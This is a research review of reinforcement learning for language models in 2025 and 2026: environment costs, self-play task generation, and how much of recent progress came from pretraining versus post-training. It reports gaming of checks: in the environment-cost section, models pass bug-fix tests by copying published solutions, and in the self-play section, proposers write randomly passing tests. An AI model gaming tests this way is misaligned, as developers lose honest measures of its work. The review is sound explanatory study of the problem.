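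## 2025 to 2026: tasks written by people and tasks models set themselves

If the gains from any one set of tasks run out, RL can keep improving a model only if someone keeps supplying new tasks. Developers still rely mainly on people to write them. Researchers have also tried to get models to write their own, which would bring RL on language models closer to AlphaGo Zero's self-play. Some models trained this way, without any human-written problems, have matched models trained with ordinary RL, but most of these experiments ran only briefly or soon stopped producing gains.

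### What tasks cost

A coding task usually consists of a copy of a software project, an instruction to fix a bug and tests that the finished code must pass. For office work, builders make imitations of products such as Excel, Slack or Airbnb, in which a model can click and type without using the real service. One imitation can support hundreds of tasks, such as turning raw sales figures into a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered prices from 18 people at AI companies and firms that supply environments.

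| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Imitation of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality imitation of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rare |
| Supply contract | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per quarter |

A developer that wants exclusive use of an environment pays four to five times as much. Even so, a task often costs less than the compute used to train on it. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, puts that compute at about $2,400 per task, so a serious flaw in a $500 task could waste almost five times the task's price.

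Estimates of total spending differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put the company's actual spending on outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. That figure excludes environments Anthropic builds itself. Both amounts are small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026.

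Money is therefore probably not the main limit on supply. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they could find experts but struggled to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't handing the job to a language model. One researcher complained of many useless environments built around buggy imitations of websites.

Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. Buyers typically want a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and about a 92% chance in 128. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a developer may drop the task for harder ones. This is consistent with Greenblatt's argument that companies need ever-better environments just to stay on trend.

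### When the scoring is wrong

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may pass the tests by copying the published solution, which it finds on the web or in a later version of the project left on the same machine.

Suppose in a group of eight attempts, one repairs the bug properly, two copy the repair from the later version and five fail. GRPO gives all three successful attempts an advantage of +1.29 and the failures −0.77. Since two of the three rewarded attempts copied, training strengthens copying more than repairing. If every attempt eventually copies, all eight get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from further training on the task. The developer has then paid for compute that partly trained the model to copy, which it may also try on other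 tasks.

Builders can close such gaps, but one supplier said it takes "many many iterations". Even a stricter test doesn't measure qualities that nobody has included in it, so several programs may pass the same tests while one is much easier to maintain. A task that no attempt solves may be impossible rather than hard, so suppliers sometimes check by having a second person solve it without seeing the answer.

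### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own puzzles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both write and solve small programming puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

Python checks the model's work in both roles. When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program on that input to find the true output. It rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Python also checks the solver's answer. The researchers supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input.

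To set the proposer's reward, the solver makes several attempts at each new puzzle:

proposer's reward = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

A puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. Barely solvable puzzles often earn nothing, however, because the solver fails every attempt in a small sample. With eight attempts and a true success rate of p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

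Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks, which the models had not practised on. Each score below is the average of the coding and mathematics results.

| Starting model | Material for RL | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | its own puzzles | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 39.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | its own puzzles | 40.2 | 50.4 |
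| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 40.2 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | its own puzzles | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | curated mathematics problems | 16.0 | 20.5 |

Absolute Zero beat the best model trained on curated problems by 1.8 points, 50.4 to 48.6, but the two models had different starting points. When both methods started from the same general-purpose Qwen model, training on curated problems produced a score 1.8 points higher than training on self-made puzzles. Curated problems also worked better for Llama. Self-made puzzles did clearly better only with the coding model, whose mathematics score rose by 15.2 points. This rise is not strong evidence that the puzzles taught new mathematics, because Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models can improve in mathematics even with random rewards. Overall, the puzzles seem to have worked about as well as curated problems, which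 is still impressive for a method that needs almost no data.

On puzzles like the ones they trained on, models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters were still improving after 200 training steps, while a 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off. Rewarding the proposer made little difference, as the average score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer without training it. The average fell to 43.8 when they no longer showed it earlier puzzles or asked it for different ones.

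### R-Zero: a majority vote instead of a checker

Python can't check the answer to a mathematics problem written in ordinary language, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a vote. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and a second copy, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer is treated as correct.

The Challenger's reward depends on s, the share of answers that match the most common one:

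Challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|, minus a penalty for repetition

A question earns 1 if five of ten answers agree and 0.2 if nine agree, minus a penalty that grows with the number of similarly worded questions in the same batch. After training the Challenger, Huang and colleagues had it write 8,000 questions and kept those on which three to seven answers agreed. They then trained the Solver on these questions for 15 steps, treating the majority answers as correct, before starting the next round.

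The table shows mathematics scores for two Qwen3 base models. The last column shows an estimate of how many of the larger model's majority answers were correct. Huang and colleagues treated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the truth.

| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | Correct majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 27.4 | 48.1 | 79% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 48.4 | 69% |
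| 3 | 25.1 | 49.1 | 63% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 46.5 | |

More than four-fifths of the larger model's gain came in the first round, and the fourth round undid the gains of the second and third. Results on the *R-Zero* website are similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 49.2 to 53.4 in the first round and then only to 54.7 by the third.

Ordinary RL on human-labelled problems brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 49.0, almost the same as R-Zero's best score. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by RL on the labelled problems reached 51.3. Training on self-made questions therefore did not replace ordinary RL, but it was useful preparation for it.

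The falling share of correct answers suggests why the loop could not continue. The Challenger wrote harder questions, but the Solver's majority answer is more often wrong on those. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and the Solver answers 12 six times out of ten and 15 three times. GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +0.82 and each 15 an advantage of −1.22, so training moves the Solver away from the correct answer and toward the shared mistake. Chengsong Huang, the lead author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that this decline is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves.

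### Self-play in real software

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied the idea to existing software projects. They started with a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model saved before its RL stage. In one role, the model breaks a working project by deleting code or undoing an old improvement, and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. In the other, it sees the requirements removed from the tests and tries to repair the code. Code from a failed repair can become a new task, with the sort of tangled error a programmer might make.

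Automatic checks rejected bad tasks before training. Enough tests had to pass in the original project, and some had to fail after the bug was added. If the bug affected several files, restoring each file alone had to make at least one failing test pass, to ensure that every change contributed to the bug. To prevent cheating, Wei and colleagues also deleted the project's history, which could contain the answer, and restored the original tests before scoring a repair.

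The reward for an invalid bug is −1. The reward for a valid bug uses Absolute Zero's formula on a different scale. R-Zero's reward instead peaks when half of the Solver's answers agree.

| Solver's success rate (agreement in R-Zero) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Software self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | not possible | −0.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.62 |
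| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

The self-play model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained with ordinary RL on the same projects, even though that model also had human-written bug reports and tests. Both runs lasted 150 steps, with 512 GPUs as the standard set-up, so they don't show whether self-play would have kept its lead in longer training.

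As in Absolute Zero, the reward for difficulty made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single success rate provides little information about how to write better bugs. Instructions mattered more. When told only to insert a bug, the model made trivial changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1, but it wrote more useful bugs when told to remove substantial pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history.

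A later test found a smaller gain. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the method on Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Over three rounds, its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, about as much as scores vary between evaluation runs. The test used a different model and began with only 101 real bug reports, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the large gain may depend on the starting model or the scale of training.

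They also found a likely cause. In a sample of 63 self-made tasks with four attempts each, all four attempts failed on 47 tasks and all four succeeded on three. Those 50 tasks (79%) gave GRPO no training signal. More attempts per task would reduce this share but require more compute.

### AlphaProof and the perfect verifier

Mathematical proof offers a stricter check than any set of software tests, because a program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used this to train AlphaProof. A version of the company's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. AlphaProof then learned to prove them through RL, using an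 approach modelled on AlphaZero.

Translation errors do less damage here than wrong answers do in R-Zero, because Lean accepts only a valid proof, even of a mistranslated problem. The model may spend time on an odd or impossible statement, but it never earns a reward for false reasoning.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest in the competition. According to Nature Asia's summary of the later paper, the researchers found limits on other kinds of difficult mathematics.

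AlphaProof is the best evidence that a loop like AlphaZero's can work outside games, but its training statements came from problems that people had written. A perfect verifier makes it safe to practise on 80 million statements, but it can't be used to choose which one a model should attempt next. Without that guidance, a system that sets its own problems can fail badly.

### Why the loops stall

A model that sets tasks can make them harder in ways that teach nothing, whereas a Go player can become a tougher opponent only by playing better. In an extreme example from Wei and colleagues, the bug-writer adds a test that passes at random a fifth of the time. The success rate then stays close to the level at which the bug-writer's reward is highest, however much the bug-fixer learns. If the rules forbid random tests, the bug-writer can make the outcome depend on an arbitrary calculation from the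 text of the repaired code, which is just as impossible to learn.

A proposer with a less devious strategy can set tasks that all test one narrow skill. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, for example, the proposer can keep adding digits forever. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should not want both sides to reach their best strategies in this kind of self-play. They recommend tying tasks to a wide range of real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. This is almost the opposite of the lesson from AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving by exploring the game as deeply as possible.

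Something like this happened in formal mathematics. In one experiment in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a model earned rewards for writing theorems that a solver could sometimes prove. Late in training, more than 80% of its theorems ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or". They were long and complicated, and practising on them did not help the solver with the problems the researchers wanted it to prove. This happened even though Lean checked every proof correctly.

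Invalid tasks cause a faster kind of failure. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and predict their output. They turned two safeguards on and off: a filter that rejected any program that crashed or gave two different outputs, and a reward based on the true output rather than on agreement among the solver's 16 attempts. The model's accuracy was about 14% before training.

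| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the true output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Agreeing with its other attempts | 67% | 0.2% |

Without the filter, the training set filled up with programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python listed the members of a set. This made the true output almost useless as a guide. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, it learned within about 200 steps to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Faulty programs earned higher rewards than sound ones because agreement was easier to reach on them.

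In a second experiment, Pu and colleagues used an invented language in which every program has exactly one output. Without a filter, models rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting accuracy, while models rewarded for agreement still collapsed. The filter was therefore essential for Python because Python allows ambiguous programs, but less important for a language whose rules exclude them. Rewarding agreement was dangerous in both languages unless something else kept bad tasks out. R-Zero can't run an equivalent check on questions in ordinary language, but it removes some bad ones by discarding those with very high or low agreement.

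When 5% of the faulty Python programs got past the filter, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but scores on separate tests still looked normal. A developer who watched only the benchmarks would have noticed the problem much later. Even with a perfect filter, progress was limited because the proposer eventually ran short of new tasks.

That loss of variety is hard to measure. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch, but *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that a Challenger can return to the same themes in later batches, or test the same skill in new words. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that, early in training, the tasks stop becoming more varied at about the time the solver's progress levels off. Standard comparisons of wording miss this change. *When Updating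 Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports that further training after that point mostly teaches a model to imitate itself.

### Running a loop for 200 rounds

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* reports the longest successful run among these experiments. It began with 3,323 Lean problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model DeepSeek had already trained to write proofs. For each unsolved problem, one copy of the model writes an easier, related theorem, and another copy attempts both. The run added a third role, the Guide, in which a copy of the model scores how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem is.

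The theorem-writer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score, so a contrived theorem earns little even if its difficulty is ideal. The difficulty score is zero for theorems that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% in each batch. Every new theorem has to help with a particular unsolved problem, so the loop is always directed at problems the solver has yet to solve.

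The system passed the estimated ceiling of the best ordinary RL method in fewer than 80 rounds. It ran for 200 rounds in total, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. It also solved more of the problems than a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, but that comparison favors the system. The DeepSeek model had four attempts per problem, while the system's smaller model had eight per round, or 1,600 in all, and trained on the same problems. The comparison with ordinary RL is better evidence that the extra theorems helped.

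Although the method is called self-play, people also chose the 3,323 problems and wrote the Guide's instructions after repeatedly reading the model's theorems and noting what was wrong with them. When the researchers stopped training the theorem-writer, the solver soon ran out of things to learn from the new theorems. CISPO, the update formula that did well in ScaleRL, did worse here than two simpler methods because the solver's attempts became too alike. When that happens, the solver proves nearly every theorem either every time or never, and the theorem-writer gets no useful signal.

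Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, asked when such a loop could grow exponentially. They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected and the theorem-writer moves through it by a suitable random walk, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. This is a rare mathematical argument for exponential growth through self-play, but it only covers the number of theorems, which could double each week while the model learns little from them. Chen and Li partly address this with a measure of variety that favors theorems from less explored parts of the network.

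Liang and colleagues kept self-play in software useful by adding a stronger model as a teacher. The teacher succeeded in at least one attempt in four on 17 of the 47 tasks that had defeated their student. After training on these solutions, the student could sometimes solve some tasks it had previously failed, and RL then continued its training. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for self-play alone, but remained below the teacher's 38.5%. A company whose own model is the best available has no such teacher, so this method is better at helping weaker models catch up than at improving the best ones.

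Other recent systems change how the tasks arise:

- *Socratic-SWE* (2026) collects lessons from a coding agent's past attempts and uses them to write tasks aimed at its weaknesses.
- *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) sends each question to three different solvers and rewards the Challenger when they disagree, because one model's uncertainty can have more than one cause.
- *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train the question-writer at all, which makes sense given how little that training added in Absolute Zero.

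None of these changes removes the need for correct answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* still trains its solver on majority votes, and several different models can make the same mistake.

### Work that no program can check

Some researchers have tried self-play without a proof checker or a set of tests. *G-Zero* (2026) extends it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) replaces the checker with a model that acts as a judge alongside the usual Challenger and Solver. Commercial developers also use language models as judges, often with a written list of criteria. A judge is more flexible than a vote because it can assess work that has no single answer, such as an essay or a business plan.

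A judge can also make consistent mistakes, and RL is very good at finding them, as DeepSeek saw when it trained R1 on a preference model's scores. The risk is greater in self-play if the judge starts as a copy of the solver, since both may make the same mistakes. The Guide in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* is safer because it only helps choose the tasks. Lean still checks whether each proof is correct, so a mistake by the Guide wastes training but doesn't reward a false proof.

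Wei and colleagues doubt that self-play can teach a model to communicate well with people. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A purely self-interested player should accept any positive offer, but real people often reject unfair ones. Two models that practise only with each other could therefore learn to play very well together but poorly with humans. Their language might also drift, since self-play doesn't reward them for keeping it readable.

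*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) finds that most self-play systems plateau early. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the approach works remarkably well where a program can verify the results, but that collapse is the normal outcome when a system lacks reliable filtering and rewards tied to reality. R-Zero is a partial exception, because majority voting worked well enough for a round or two. None of these studies shows a comparable loop improving for hundreds of rounds on work that only a model can judge.

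### Where the conditions of Go now hold

Language models now have some of the advantages that made self-play work in Go, but only in some fields.

| Condition | Formal mathematics | Programming | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | yes | yes for small puzzles, partly for real projects | no |
| Cheap attempts | yes | yes for small puzzles, less so for large projects | depends on the work |
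| Reliable result | yes, for whether a proof is valid | only as good as the tests | no |
| Tasks that stay useful as the model improves | for 200 rounds, with a Guide and human-chosen goals | for 150 to 200 steps | not shown |

Of the tasks models set themselves, those in formal mathematics are the easiest to check. Programming puzzles are nearly as easy, but they cover a narrow range of skills, and a model that practises only with a Python interpreter can't learn what real projects contain. Working inside existing projects fixes that, though attempts are slower and the checks are weaker.

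The last condition is the hardest to meet. In Go, the goal of winning never changes, and a stronger opponent always makes it harder to reach. A language model that writes its own tasks also has to choose what is worth learning. In the longest run so far, people made that choice by supplying 3,323 problems for the model to work toward.

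## Late 2026: how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning

The cost of RL and the supply of tasks will matter more for future progress if RL produced most of the recent gains. Benchmark scores can't show whether it did, because developers changed several things at once. In November and December 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of their pre-RL models. Researchers can now compare models whose pretraining was about equally good.

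### A speed-up with several possible causes

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index (ECI) grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, although OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, only in September. The April estimate may be imprecise, since Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October.

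Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checks how well each curve predicts later scores. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning models gain 14 ECI points a year and other models gain 6.

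Timing can't show which change was responsible, because within a few months developers used more RL, let models use more compute on each task and had them write long chains of thought. Comparing the two lines also largely means comparing earlier models with later ones, since the last record-setting model without reasoning was GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The remaining measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers had done little RL under such conditions. If RL on checkable tasks caused the speed-up, one would expect this pattern of faster progress in mathematics and programming than elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

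Companies also sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous author's comment thread still running in late 2026, points out that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024 and that Anthropic did so in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by about 21 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic may have started large-scale RL on reasoning later. It released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the model's training cost. The main rival explanation is that AI agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

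### Measuring a model before RL

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on text that the models had not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens:

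loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 25% the loss would be 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart shows the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss itself.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. OpenAI reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

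Pachocki argues that most other techniques in AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of text. Developers measure loss on the base model, so loss doesn't reflect any of that harnessing. Differences in scores between models with the same loss therefore show how much the later stages can add.

### Same loss, very different scores

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists his comparisons, which use Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The table adds Epoch AI's scores. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, it uses OpenAI's chart as read in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

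| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | | 153.3 |
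| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5's | | 158.7 |

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Their losses are almost equal, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 higher on Epoch AI's. At the rate models without reasoning improve, an 18-point gain would take about three years, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was larger than o3 and had a clearly lower loss, but it had no reasoning stage and scored about 10 to 12 points lower.

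Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Only 3.7 Sonnet was a reasoning model, so the October update's 3-point gain must have come from something other than long chains of thought.

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 reflects everything that changed after pretraining, not just RL. o3 thinks much longer before it answers, so part of the gain depends on compute that OpenAI has to pay for with every answer, as Ord found with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI also had 11 months to improve its example solutions, tasks and training methods. And GPT-4o had already had some RL on human preferences, so the comparison isn't between a model with RL and one without it.

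Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal base models either. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and two models could predict code equally well but differ in their knowledge of medicine. But SemiAnalysis reports that o1 and o3 both started from GPT-4o's base model, which makes a large hidden difference unlikely.

On Anthropic's index, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3, which used about ten times more RL compute than o1, scored another 6.5 points higher. Introducing RL on reasoning seems to have raised the score much more than the next tenfold increase in RL compute did, which is consistent with Ord's view that the gains requiring little compute came early.

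DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it built V3 and R1 on the same base model. Epoch AI's index puts V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. R1 gained those 6.6 points, about a year's progress for models without reasoning, from extra training that cost about 5% as much as pretraining.

### Pretraining loss begins to fall faster

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (everything after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

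*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would take more than five years at the old rate.

METR left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the steeper slope doesn't depend on it. But the data cover only 13 models from one company, and METR discusses what further data would help interpret them. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

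Pretraining research may not have become seven times faster. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and unused computing capacity within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the chart was too flat before 2026 because OpenAI kept building new models on an old base, and it has been too steep since.

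Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model with a loss of about 0.76 in November 2026. That average supports a more modest figure, roughly twice the rate METR found before 2026, but doesn't rule out a real acceleration. The loss of OpenAI's next few base models should fall more slowly if the company was working through a backlog, and keep falling quickly if its research has lastingly improved.

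Ord suspects that the measurement may distort the curve. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on. It also switched to a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If a passage takes 25 tokens and a model's average loss on it is 0.900, a model that predicts the passage equally well using 24 longer tokens will have an average loss of 0.9375. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An uncorrected switch could therefore hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though it shouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 if both use the same tokenizer.

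### Dividing the gains in open models

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the division directly. Anyone can download open models and test their base versions on the same text. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted this formula:

ECI = a + b × pretraining loss + c × release date

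The yearly gain among models whose base versions predict text equally well, c, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) remained among models with the same loss.

Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers and used only text written after the models' training data ended. The result was similar for code, web pages and other text. This weakens one of Ord's objections to OpenAI's chart, that recent models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code.

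The 52% includes gains from longer thinking, better example solutions and distillation from stronger models, as well as from RL. But all 19 models were reasoning models, so the figure leaves out the large jump that came with the first of them. OpenAI's releases suggest faster progress from work done after pretraining. Epoch AI's index rose by 10.6 points between o1 and GPT-5.2, which were released a year apart with little change in loss.

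### Kaplan's reply and the proposal to cap loss

Pachocki published the data to support a safety proposal. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross any limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. How much progress such a limit would prevent depends on how much of that progress comes from pretraining.

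Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response, and it also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, not their levels. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't measure what RL adds, and developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. A cap would also push companies to put more effort into RL, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

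According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a cap but think current base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable AI despite the cap. If Ivanov's estimate for open models also holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown may be smaller, because a company that could no longer improve its base models would put more people and compute into everything else.

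Kaplan prefers to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Better algorithms can improve either pretraining or RL, so this doesn't settle how much credit RL deserves. It matters more for the argument about cost, because Ord's estimates and the curves from Khatri and colleagues describe the gains from extra compute when the method stays the same. If better methods produced most of the gains, past progress needed much less compute than those curves would imply.

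### Why the two stages are hard to separate

Four OpenAI models make it possible to compare a change in pretraining with a change in post-training. The scores are from Epoch AI's index.

| Pretraining loss | Without long reasoning | With later post-training |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.90 | GPT-4o: 128.8 | GPT-5.2: 153.3 |
| About 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137.6 | GPT-5.5: 158.7 |

The total gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 is 29.9 points, and the split between pretraining and post-training depends on which is counted first. If pretraining is counted first, with GPT-4.5 as the intermediate step, it adds 8.8 points and post-training adds 21.1. If post-training is counted first, with GPT-5.2 as the intermediate step, it adds 24.5 points and pretraining adds 5.4. Post-training therefore accounts for about 70% to 82% of the gain. This range is rough because GPT-5.5 came out four months after GPT-5.2 and probably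 had better post-training as well as a better base. Most of the recent fall in loss came after GPT-5.5, so pretraining's share has probably grown since.

A better base model can also make RL work better, as Shen and colleagues found in chess. In that case, some of the improvement during RL is a delayed benefit of pretraining. In the four OpenAI scores, post-training added slightly less to the better base model, but these scores are a poor test of the effect because the amount of RL also differed.

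Developers also plan pretraining around the needs of RL. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading companies train models on up to 100 times as much text as would be best for pretraining alone. A smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run, which matters because RL requires enormous numbers of attempts. It also has a higher loss than a larger model could have reached with the same pretraining compute. A company may thus accept worse pretraining results to get more out of RL, and a chart of pretraining loss would not show what it gained.

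RL can improve pretraining in return. Patel and Han trained small models using various combinations of methods and public datasets that dated from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. They judged the models by ten fairly easy benchmarks and warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Still, if data is the main source of progress in pretraining, a model that can select, rewrite or generate good text can help train its successor's base model. RL-trained models can do all three, and companies already widely use synthetic data.

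Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data extends the supply of useful text. If it does, part of the fall in loss since February 2026 may have come from earlier RL, even though every chart would show it as progress from pretraining.

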